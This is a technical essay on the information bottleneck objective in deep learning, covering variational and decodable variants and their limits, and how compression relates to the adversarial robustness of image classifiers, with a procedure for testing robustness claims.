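Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, study the case where Y is a function of X. Most classification datasets fit this description, if only because each training image usually occurs once, with one label. The representation's information about the label then has two upper limits, I(X;T) and H(Y). For β of at least 1, these give

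I(X;T) − β I(Y;T) ≥ (1 − β) I(Y;T) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y).

An encoder that outputs the label reaches this minimum, because I(X;T) and I(Y;T) both equal H(Y). It is therefore optimal for every β above 1. At β = 1 it ties with every encoder for which I(X;T) = I(Y;T), including one that outputs a constant, and below 1 the constant encoder is optimal. Raising β therefore changes the optimum abruptly at 1, rather than gradually increasing how much information the encoder keeps, as people usually expect.

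Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term, so that the objective to minimise is I(X;T)² − β I(Y;T). If both mutual informations equal r, this is r² − βr, which is lowest at r = β/2. Changing β therefore now moves the optimum smoothly until r reaches H(Y).

The squared version still does not make the intermediate solutions useful. Consider an encoder that outputs the label with probability α and an uninformative blank symbol otherwise. Its mutual information with the input and with the label are both α H(Y), and no encoder with the same I(X;T) can have more information about the label. With ten equally common classes and α = 0.30, both values are 1 bit. An encoder that sorts the classes into two groups of five has the same two values. The objective therefore gives the same score to the encoder that outputs a blank 70% of the time, to a grouping that puts border collies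 with golden retrievers and keeps teapots apart, and to an arbitrary grouping of the same sizes, so compression need not group similar classes together. The encoder with the blank symbol even allows higher accuracy than the groupings, 37% against 20%.

When labels are deterministic and a network makes no errors on its training data, every layer also keeps all the information about the label. The network's decisions have all H(Y) bits, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer, so the layers can differ only in how much other information they keep. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested that early layers keep label information at the expense of compression, while later layers do the reverse. They demonstrated this trade-off on a problem with deliberately noisy labels, where the argument above does not apply.

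Kolchinsky and colleagues show that all three results still hold approximately when the labels are slightly noisy. If the labels are within ε of being deterministic, the error is at most on the order of ε log(1/ε).

They tested the results on MNIST, using a network with a two-neuron layer T to which they added standard normal noise. The loss was cross-entropy plus an estimate of I(X;T) weighted by β. This ordinary objective produced three kinds of solution, depending on β. With β = 0, T carried about 8 nats of information about the image, and the digits formed spread-out clusters. With a moderate β, T kept only the label information, about 2.3 nats, in ten tight clusters. With a larger β, all the digits collapsed into one cluster. This happened at β ≈ 2.2 rather than the theoretical value of 1, a difference they attributed to practical details of the optimization.

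The squared objective gave ten, six, three and finally one cluster as the weight on compression increased. In one solution with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had its own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

This is a problem for anyone who interprets the intermediate compromises between compression and prediction. Someone who wants the representation to keep exactly the label can use almost any β above 1.

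### The variational bottleneck loss

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known practical version. Its encoder is random, so each input x gives a distribution p(t|x), and it replaces each mutual information term with a bound that a network can compute.

For the label term, let q(y|t) be the probability that the head assigns to label y given t. The head's cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|T) by the average KL divergence of q from P(Y|T), so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Y;T).

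For the compression term, choose a fixed distribution r(t) that does not depend on the input. Writing log p(t|x)/r(t) as log p(t|x)/p(t) + log p(t)/r(t) and averaging gives

average of D( p(t|X) ‖ r(t) ) = I(X;T) + D( p(t) ‖ r(t) ).

The left side needs only the encoder and r, and it is never below I(X;T). Substituting both bounds into the bottleneck objective, dropping the constant H(Y) and dividing by β gives the variational bottleneck loss:

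cross-entropy + (1/β) × average of D( p(t|X) ‖ r(t) ).

Most implementations make p(t|x) a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the encoder computes for each neuron, and take r to be standard normal. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes out the loss with these choices. The penalty for each neuron, in nats, is then

½ ( μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1 ),

which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. To train the encoder by gradient descent, one computes t = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number. The randomness then comes from outside the network, and the gradient can pass through μ and σ.

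The head predicts Y from T alone, which treats X as adding nothing about Y once T is known. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the original bottleneck assumes instead that T depends on Y only through X. If both assumptions held exactly, T would contain all the label information in X, and there would be no trade-off to make. The paper shows that the original assumption can be dropped by optimizing a lower bound on I(Y;T) that follows from the deep model.

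The normal encoder is another restriction. *The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) shows that the encoder that minimises this kind of loss is generally not normal. In its example, each observation is z² plus noise, so a large observation could have come from either of two values of z, but a normal distribution has only one peak. During training, the decoder adapted to the normal encoder and became mostly linear in z, even though its formula included a z² term and could have represented the true relationship.

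### What depends on the coordinates

The variational loss equals the exact objective, up to the constant and the division by β, plus two gaps:

average of D( P(Y|T) ‖ q(Y|T) ) + (1/β) D( p(t) ‖ r(t) ).

Recoding T by an invertible map doesn't change the exact objective, but it can change both gaps because q and r stay fixed. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, note that the bound is exact only when q = P(Y|T) and r = p(t). If q and r could adapt perfectly to every recoding, the gaps would vanish and the bound would be the same for all of them.

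A single neuron shows how much the scale matters. Suppose two equally likely inputs give T means of 0.8 and −0.8, both with σ = 0.6, and we then rescale T, including its noise.

| Representation | I(X;T) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| T/2 | 0.68 bits | 1.20 bits |
| T | 0.68 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 2T | 0.68 bits | 1.90 bits |

The penalty is therefore smallest at one particular scale, whereas mutual information doesn't depend on scale. Even at that scale, the penalty exceeds I(X;T) by about 0.06 bits, because the combined distribution for the two inputs has two humps and r has only one. Bending the activation space can likewise change the penalty.

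On the label side, Amjad and Geiger split the bound into two steps. If Ỹ is the network's output, then I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;Ỹ), because the head's layers may lose information. I(Y;Ỹ) is at least H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, because the head's predicted probabilities may be wrong. This is why networks A and B in the four-input example had different cross-entropies despite equal I(Y;T).

If T lowers the head's loss by too little to offset the penalty, training pushes every p(t|x) toward r until the encoder's output no longer depends on its input. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

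### Amjad and Geiger's remedies

The variational loss combines several changes to the original objective. Amjad and Geiger examine such changes separately, checking each one against the properties they want a classifier's representation to have. The table summarizes their analysis. Every change makes the compression term finite.

| Change | Gradient on a finite dataset | Simple decoding | Robustness |
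|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a hard decision rule first | no | yes | no |
| Read the outputs as probabilities | yes | encouraged | not by itself |
| Add noise inside the network | yes | encouraged | encouraged |
| Sort T into bins when computing the cost | no | yes, if the bins are coarse | no |
| Add noise only when computing the cost | yes | encouraged | encouraged |

Applying the threshold of 0.5 and computing the objective on the decision Ŷ breaks the tie between A and B. I(X;Ŷ) is 1 bit for both, but only A's decisions contain any information about the label, so A scores 1 − β and B scores 1. The compression term becomes almost useless, since a yes-or-no decision cannot hold more than 1 bit. There is still no gradient to follow, because a small change to the weights seldom changes a decision. Using decisions doesn't help with robustness either. If two networks agree on every input in the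 data, the objective gives them the same score, even if one changes its answer abruptly just outside the data.

A softer rule treats the output as the probability of answering 1 and draws the answer at random. I(X;Ŷ) is then 0.40 bits for both networks, while I(Y;Ŷ) is 0.39 bits for A and still zero for B. These values change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent works. But the compression term penalizes even correct confidence. If A became perfectly confident and output only 0 and 1, its compression term would rise from 0.40 bits to 1 bit. Amjad and Geiger advise choosing β carefully or dropping the term.

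Adding noise inside the network makes mutual information depend on the distances between representations. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to T, both networks have I(X;T) of about 1.16 bits. A keeps nearly all of its label information, but B keeps only 0.16 bits, because it places inputs with different labels just 0.1 apart. The encoder can counteract the noise by making its outputs larger. The table gives the bottleneck objective for β = 3, where lower is better.

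| Outputs, with noise of 0.1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| Ten times larger | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Stretching B improves its score considerably, but its labels are no easier to separate with a threshold. The noise becomes negligible and the networks tie again. So noise helps only if something limits the scale of T. The variational loss does this through the μ² in its penalty, and activations with a fixed range also do it. One can also set the noise to a fixed fraction of the layer's standard deviation, so that stretching changes nothing.

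When the noise exists only in the calculation of the cost, the network can instead lower the cost by shrinking its activations, without discarding any information. Suppose we measure compression at a hidden layer and prediction at the output. The encoder can divide the hidden activations by a thousand, which drives the measured I(X;T) toward zero, and the next layer can scale them back up. Amjad and Geiger therefore insist that the noise or bins adapt to the activations, so that rescaling alone cannot lower the cost.

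The entry "encouraged" under robustness also needs qualification. Noise in T trains the head to tolerate small changes to T, but whether the whole network tolerates small changes to its input depends on how much the encoder magnifies them.

With bins, each term can use a different set, for example a threshold for the label and four levels for compression. The coarse threshold makes the objective more sensitive to simple decoding than finer bins do. Amjad and Geiger also consider replacing the two terms with other quantities, as the variational loss does. They observe that the useful changes all encourage geometric compression, into tight clusters. They conclude that designing penalties for the desired properties may be more fruitful than repairing the bottleneck objective.

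### The decodable bottleneck

Yann Dubois and colleagues kept the bottleneck's form but changed how it measures information. Their decodable information bottleneck, from *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020), replaces both terms with usable information for a chosen predictive family V. In simplified form, one minimises

I_V(T → N) − β I_V(T → Y),

where N is a description of the input that, together with the label, identifies it. There are many such descriptions, and the method combines several of them.

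For the four inputs, N could indicate whether the input is among the first two or the last two. If V is the set of logistic decoders, they can predict the label perfectly from A's representation but can predict N no better than chance, so the objective is −β. From B's representation, they can predict N perfectly but the label no better than chance, so the objective is 1. If V contained every function, both networks would score 1 − β. Limiting the decoder therefore makes both terms of the objective differ between A and B, without any noise.

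The compression term is now directly connected to generalization. A classifier can memorize individual training examples only if it can tell apart examples with the same label. If no decoder in V can do that from T, no classifier in V can memorize them from T. Dubois and colleagues used the objective to train encoders in their main experiments, on image classification, and then trained new classifiers on the representations. They report that the objective can keep the gap between the classifiers' training and test performance small, and that their measure helps to predict how well other networks generalize.

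The guarantee covers only classifiers in V, so a more powerful classifier may still find the details and memorize them. Training is also harder, because minimising I_V(T → N) means training the encoder against decoders that are also learning.

### Learning first and compressing later

A network trained with the variational loss is specific to one value of β. Tavakoli and Bose split the encoder so that only part of it depends on β. They train a representation U = F(X) once, without a compression penalty, and then use a compressor to turn U into a noisy T for each value of β.

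The idea comes from the case where X and Y are jointly normal, which has a known exact solution. The best encoder computes weighted sums of the inputs, multiplies each by a gain, and adds noise. Only the gains depend on β. If the i-th sum has correlation ρᵢ with its counterpart in Y, its squared gain is (βρᵢ² − 1)/(1 − ρᵢ²), or zero when that is negative. A sum with correlation 0.8 therefore has a nonzero gain only when β exceeds about 1.56, and one with correlation 0.5 only when β exceeds 4.

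For other distributions, the theorem depends on the label information that F loses,

ε = I(X;Y) − I(F(X);Y).

If ε = 0, the best compressor on U does exactly as well as the best encoder on X, for every β. Averaging any encoder p(t|x) over the inputs that share the same U gives a new encoder that needs only U. Since U determines the label probabilities, the averaging leaves the joint distribution of T and Y unchanged. It also cannot increase the information T carries about X, so the new encoder's objective is no worse.

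If ε is positive and there are K classes, the loss from using U is at most

τ ln(K − 1) + h(τ), with τ = √(ε/2),

where h(τ) is the entropy in nats of an event with probability τ, and the formula applies while τ ≤ 1 − 1/K. (The loss here is measured on H(Y|T) + I(X;T)/β.) With a finite set of inputs, the loss also approaches ε as β grows, so any F that loses label information must pay for it somewhere. The upper bound is loose. On MNIST, Tavakoli and Bose put ε at roughly 0.009 nats, which gives a bound of 0.39 nats, more than three times the network's entire cross-entropy of 0.116.

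The theorem assumes that the compressor can be any random function of U. The usual choice is to add normal noise, which can be worse than the best compressor even when the representation is perfect. Suppose the label is the product of two random signs, flipped 10% of the time, and F computes the product, so ε = 0. The best compressor then flips the product at random with a probability that depends on β. For β above about 1.56, a compressor that rescales the product and adds normal noise is strictly worse.

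The theorem also barely narrows down which F to learn. Every injective F has ε = 0, including the raw input, a random invertible network and the encoder of B. The theorem allows the compressor and head to be as complicated as necessary, so they can do all the untangling. In the experiments, the compressor received the ten class probabilities from a trained classifier rather than an arbitrary sufficient representation, and those probabilities are about as easy to read as a representation can be.

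Those experiments used four image datasets and eight values of β from 2 to 200. Across all of them, the separated networks averaged 65.6% accuracy, against 57.3% for variational networks trained separately for each β, and took about half as long to train. The advantage was 1.6 percentage points at the weakest compression. At the strongest it was about 20 points, because many of the variational networks had collapsed or nearly collapsed.

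However, the separated networks had a slightly worse loss, 1.49 against 1.41, and their predicted probabilities were less reliable. Tavakoli and Bose have shown a way to avoid collapse that takes little computation, but they have not shown that their networks come closer to the bottleneck optimum.

### Two explanations for the successes

Amjad and Geiger write that networks trained with the variational bottleneck loss achieve state-of-the-art generalization and resist adversarial inputs better. They also mention related methods that recognize unfamiliar data.

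One explanation for this is the information principle. Discarding details irrelevant to the label leaves less to overfit, and the variational loss is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective, so making the loss small makes the objective small too. The MNIST experiment gives this explanation some support. With noise in the layer but no compression term, the clusters stayed spread out. Adding the estimate of I(X;T) tightened them, so the noise alone was not responsible.

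Amjad and Geiger favor the other explanation, that the good results come at least partly from the substitutions. The exact objective has the same value for a tidy representation and a scrambled one, so it cannot explain why training finds the tidy one. They also point to invertible networks that classify images very well. I(X;T) is the same in every layer of such a network whatever its weights are, so good generalization does not require this kind of compression.

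The MNIST experiment also supports this account. In theory, the encoder that sometimes discards its input meets the objective as well as the clusters do. Training never produced it because the network's encoder, a fixed function plus normal noise, cannot represent it.

The second account seems stronger for simple decoding, because every term that separates A from B comes from the noise, the fixed distribution or the limited head. The information principle better explains why a noisy layer drops details at all. But Amjad and Geiger's case is mainly theoretical and relies on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. A more direct test would do as Tschannen and colleagues did for InfoMax and hold the exact mutual informations constant while varying the head or the fixed distribution r. A simpler check is to train the same noisy network with the penalty's weight set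 to zero and see whether it does just as well, which would show that the compression term was not what helped.

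## Judge robustness separately from information

Robustness is the stability of a network's decisions under small changes to its input. An information value computed on a dataset cannot establish it. Mutual information does not depend on the distances between representations, so it cannot show how close a network is to changing its decision. Measures that do depend on distance are still limited by the dataset, which contains nothing about how the network treats other inputs. Amjad and Geiger illustrate each problem with a pair of small networks.

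### Two pairs of networks

Each network in the first pair is a single ReLU neuron that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Network D adds them, and network E outputs x₂ alone. Here are their outputs on four equally likely inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | T in network D | T in network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.02) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| (0.4, 0.01) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| (0.01, 0.6) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
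| (0.02, 0.9) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |

Both networks keep all four inputs distinct, so I(X;T) is 2 bits, I(Y;T) is 1 bit and the bottleneck objective is 2 − β for each. A threshold of 0.5 on D and 0.25 on E classifies every input correctly. (Amjad and Geiger let the inputs fill two thin rectangles, which makes I(X;T) infinite and lets D's outputs for the two classes overlap very slightly. Four points avoid both complications.)

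Suppose noise lowers x₂ in the third input from 0.6 to 0.4. D then outputs 0.41, the same as for the second input, which has the other label, so no head could tell the two apart, even after retraining. E outputs 0.4, still well above its threshold. Across all four inputs, moving each coordinate by a little over 0.045 can change D's decision, while changing E's takes more than 0.23.

A measure that depends on distances in T would reflect this difference. The gap between the classes is 0.2 in D and 0.58 in E, so D would lose more of its label information than E if noise were added to T.

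No such measure helps with the second pair. In a simplified version, the input is a single number, which is 0.1 or 0.2 for label 0 and 0.8 or 0.9 for label 1. Network F outputs 0 for inputs below 0.45 and 1 for inputs above 0.55, and rises from 0 to 1 in between. Network G does the same but rises between 0.205 and 0.215.

On the four inputs, networks F and G both output 0, 0, 1 and 1. Any quantity computed from the inputs, labels and representations is therefore the same for both, including cross-entropy, usable information and mutual information with added noise. Both networks also reach the minimum of the bottleneck objective for β above 1, and their outputs have zero slope at all four inputs. Yet raising the input 0.2 to 0.22 changes G's answer but not F's.

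A larger dataset would separate F from G if it contained inputs like 0.22, but only because using it would in effect test the networks on perturbed inputs. Adding random noise to the data would help less, because an image has thousands of coordinates and random noise may rarely change them in the one combination that alters the decision.

### Robust error

Robust error counts the inputs on which some allowed change leads to a wrong decision. In the form that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, it is

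robust error = average over (x, y) of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ decision(x + Δ) ≠ y ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The norm ‖Δ‖ measures the size of a change, and ε is the largest size allowed. In most of the experiments below, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

The ordinary error is zero for all four networks. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, the robust error is 50% for D and zero for E. If the input can change by up to 0.12, the robust error is zero for F and 50% for G, because both of G's label-0 inputs can pass 0.215.

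The definition assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. When that assumption fails, a network can have a low robust error because its prediction stays the same even when the true label changes.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Suppose a classifier must tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and computes the radius from only the first 99 coordinates. It will be right on practically every random point, since one coordinate usually contributes little to the radius. But if we take a point on the inner sphere and increase its last coordinate until it lies on the outer one, the classifier's answer stays the same even though the true class has changed.

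Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe this example and call the altered point an invariance-based adversarial example. To look for the same failure in image classifiers, they built networks that are invertible from the pixels to the final layer. The final layer has as many numbers as the image, but the decision uses only a few of them, one score per class (10 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs).

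Because the network is invertible, they could combine the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and run the network backwards. The resulting image generally looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 30.4%. An approximate version of the procedure also worked on an ordinary ResNet, so invertibility did not cause the effect.

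The encoder had lost no information, since the final layer as a whole determines the image. On the MNIST data, a classifier using the class scores had a test error of 0.39%, so by Fano's inequality the scores contained at least 3.27 of the label's 3.32 bits. A separate classifier trained on the unused numbers had an error of 0.34%. The label could therefore be predicted from either part of the final layer, but the decision depended only on the class scores.

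Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy. Write L for the class scores and R for the rest of the layer. By the chain rule,

I(Y;X) = I(Y;L) + I(Y;R|L).

Training with cross-entropy raises I(Y;L), but once L determines the label on the training data, it does not reward the network for using the other evidence in R. One remedy is to add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from R, and to train the encoder to make that classifier fail. If I(Y;R) reaches zero, L provably keeps all the available label information when the inputs change, provided that the change does not make R more informative about the label and that no label information is available only from L and R together.

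The new loss raised the classifier's error on R to 27.7% and left the error on L at 0.38%. Swapping R between images then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information from R, but a classifier that is right 72.3% of the time implies that at least 1.6 bits remain. Their theorem's main condition was therefore far from satisfied.

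They also tested a version of MNIST in which the position of one extra pixel reveals the class during training. When that pixel was removed at test time, the error of an invertible network trained with cross-entropy rose from zero to 57.1%. Training with the new loss reduced this to 34.7%. (The larger gain they emphasise, about 38 points, compares the new loss with a ResNet.) Measuring I(Y;L) on the training distribution could not have revealed this problem, because the extra pixel alone was enough to maximise it.

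Training against small perturbations can make this kind of failure worse. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST network whose answer provably stays correct on 87% of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for changes within that limit that make human labelers see a different digit. An automated search succeeded on 37% of 100 images, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. The network agreed with the labelers on 60% of the automatically altered images. On the hand-altered ones it agreed with them 12% of the time, which is about chance.

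The guarantee was correct, but it required the network to give one answer to images that people see as different digits. Reducing ε helps with those images but leaves others unprotected, because two pictures of the same digit can be further apart than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues show that no simple distance is likely to solve this. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labeled example, so constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying the images. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust to changes this large, and they expect the same conflict on other datasets once networks become robust enough.

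### Bottleneck training as a defence

In the first tests of the variational loss, compressing the representation seemed to make networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake. One reason to expect this is that an encoder that discards irrelevant details gives an attacker fewer of them to exploit.

In 2020, Ian Fischer and Alexander Alemi made stronger claims for a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck. It replaces the single fixed distribution in the variational loss with one for each class. If the encoder's distribution and the class's distribution are both normal with variance 1, the penalty on an input x with label y is

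½ ‖μ(x) − μ_y‖² nats,

where μ(x) is the mean of T for that input and μ_y is the center for its class. Training therefore pulls each class into a cluster. Fischer and Alemi reported that such networks could beat adversarially trained ones, which learn from perturbed examples, without losing accuracy on unaltered images.

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, repeated the tests with stronger searches for harmful changes. Most searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss is flat or jagged around an image, the gradient may not lead the search to harmful changes that exist. This is called gradient obfuscation, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

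On MNIST, the variational networks did much better than an undefended network when the search for harmful pixel changes took a single step. But they stayed above 10% accuracy even when every pixel could change by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid gray. No classifier can beat guessing on solid gray images, so the search must have missed harmful changes. When Korshunova and colleagues limited changes to 0.2 and restarted a multi-step search from enough random points, accuracy fell to zero. With a limit of 0.1, the multi-step search could make the variational networks look less robust than the undefended one.

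On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Under a standard multi-step search with one start, some undefended networks implausibly outscored an adversarially trained network with a reported accuracy of 45.8%. Under a much stronger combination of searches, the undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The conditional bottleneck networks varied widely between random initializations, and the best scored 15.8%, compared with more than 90% on unaltered images.

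Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of these models. They said their experiments did not show conclusively whether bottleneck training gives any advantage over no defence. Some conditional networks had robustness clearly above zero, but part of that margin may have come from attacks that still failed to find existing adversarial examples.

They also built a problem in which the ideal bottleneck solution is robust. One feature lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always gives the label. The other lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The data cover every combination of the two, so an encoder that keeps only the label must ignore the weaker feature throughout that range. A trained variational classifier still relied partly on the weaker feature, and shifting that feature by 1 caused errors. The exact objective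 would have given a robust solution, so the failure came from the substitute loss or its optimization.

### Replies and further checks

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, agreed that the noise-based methods resist adversarial perturbations poorly, and attributed this to the noise. They instead estimate I(X;T) by training another network to distinguish true pairs of inputs and representations from mismatched ones, while the encoder is trained to lower the estimate. They report better robustness than several other bottleneck methods. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the two networks' opposing effects on the estimate, and the objective does not measure how the encoder responds to the worst nearby input.

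Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* that a bottleneck leaves networks vulnerable to adversarial attack because the features it keeps mix the content of an image with incidental style, such as the background. Their method adds noise to a late layer several times, divides each resulting change in the output by the size of the noise, and penalizes differences between these ratios. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for adversarial changes of up to 8/255.

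| Training | Unaltered images | Multi-step search | Combined searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Variational bottleneck | 91.9% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| Causal bottleneck | 91.8% | 35.9% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial training | 85.4% | 61.2% | not reported |

One of the combined searches uses no gradients, which makes 28.7% more credible than a score from a single gradient-based search. Hua and colleagues also list four checks for gradient obfuscation, two of which are the same. They found that a multi-step search does more damage than a single step, that searches with access to the network do more damage than searches without it, and that accuracy falls to chance or below when the changes are large enough. The evidence that access matters is thin, since the multi-step scores were 35.9% with access and 36.0% without.

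Passing such checks does not show that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds trainable noise to a network's weights or activations. The defence had passed the five-point list that many papers take their checks from, including some on noise-based defences. In one ResNet-50 experiment with changes of up to 4/255, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under a multi-step search from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

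All their noisy networks lost their advantage under the averaged multi-step search, including a transformer tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This result does not refute Hua and colleagues, because the defence tested is not a bottleneck. But their causal bottleneck also relies on noise, and they report no search that averages over it. These studies, the latest from 2022, do not settle whether bottleneck training alone makes a network more robust.

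### Objectives that include perturbations

Korshunova and colleagues mention a related 2020 study of autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their inputs. The study attributed autoencoders' lack of robustness to an objective that does not control the encoder outside the data. Networks F and G have the same problem. Two proposals from 2020 include the neighborhood of each input in the objective in different ways.

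Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh added a penalty based on Fisher information. In one version, the encoder minimises

−I(Y;T) + γ I(X;T) + λ Φ(T|X), with Φ(T|X) = average of ‖∇ₓ log p(t|x)‖².

The gradient measures how quickly the probability of a representation t changes with the input x. If the encoder computes a mean μ(x) and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, the penalty Φ becomes the average of ‖J(x)‖²/σ², where J is the matrix of slopes of μ and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.1, Φ is 200 for network D, whose slopes are 1 and 1, and 100 for E, whose slopes are 0 and 1, so the penalty favors E.

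Fisher information depends on the units of x but not on invertible maps of T, so the geometry comes from the input. Φ also limits how much a small change to the input can affect the representation. For a change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of T is at most about ½‖Δ‖²Φ nats at that input, where ‖Δ‖ is now ordinary distance. This bound holds only close to each input. F and G have zero slope at all four of their inputs, so Φ is zero for both, and the penalty can distinguish them only if it includes points between the data.

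Sicheng Zhu, Xiao Zhang and David Evans instead considered the worst perturbed version of the whole dataset. Their encoder g solves

maximise over g the minimum over X′ of I(X′; g(X′)),

where X′ ranges over every distribution that one can make from X by moving each input by at most ε. The geometry enters through the distance that defines ε. With ε = 0.12, the minimum is 1 bit for F and zero for G, because all four of G's inputs can end up with an output of 1. Ordinary mutual information separates F from G here because the calculation includes inputs outside the data.

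A low minimum limits how robust any head on the encoder can be. If the minimum is 1 bit on a problem with ten balanced classes, Fano's inequality implies that every head on that encoder has a robust error of at least about 40%. A high minimum guarantees much less, because all encoders that are injective over the whole input space have the same minimum, just as they all score the same under InfoMax.

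The perturbation that minimizes information may also leave the decisions unchanged. If each coordinate of D's inputs can move by 0.1, the minimum information about the input is 1 bit, reached by moving both label-0 inputs to an output of 0.3 and both label-1 inputs to 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies all of them correctly. Measuring information about the label instead reveals D's weakness, which is that inputs from different classes can meet at an output of 0.51. The minimum of I(Y;g(X′)) is therefore 0.5 bits for D, compared with 1 bit for E.

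### A procedure for testing robustness

Suppose someone claims that a compressed representation makes an image classifier more robust. This claim is about the classifier's decisions, so checking it mostly means testing them.

1. State which changes the network should withstand, such as a limit on each pixel, a rotation of a few degrees or a change of background. Show people some of the most heavily altered images, and reduce the limit if they no longer agree on the label.
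2. Measure accuracy under those changes with several kinds of search. Include a multi-step search with many restarts, one that uses no gradients, and one that transfers changes found on another network. If the classifier contains noise, average over it. Count an input as robust only if every search fails on it, and treat the resulting accuracy as an upper limit unless there is a proof.
3. Increase the allowed change until no classifier could succeed. If accuracy stays above chance, the searches are too weak, and the results at smaller limits are suspect too.
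4. Test changes that should alter the answer, such as turning one digit into another or removing a cue that gave away the class in training. A network that never changes its answer will do well in step 2 on the inputs it classifies correctly, and fail here.
5. Compare the result with an undefended network and an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, using several random initializations. Include the same network trained with its compression weight set to zero.
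6. Report information values last, with the noise, bins or family of decoders behind them. They may help to explain a difference in robustness that the other steps have found. If I(X;T) falls by 3 bits and accuracy under perturbation stays the same, the network has become more compressed and no more robust.
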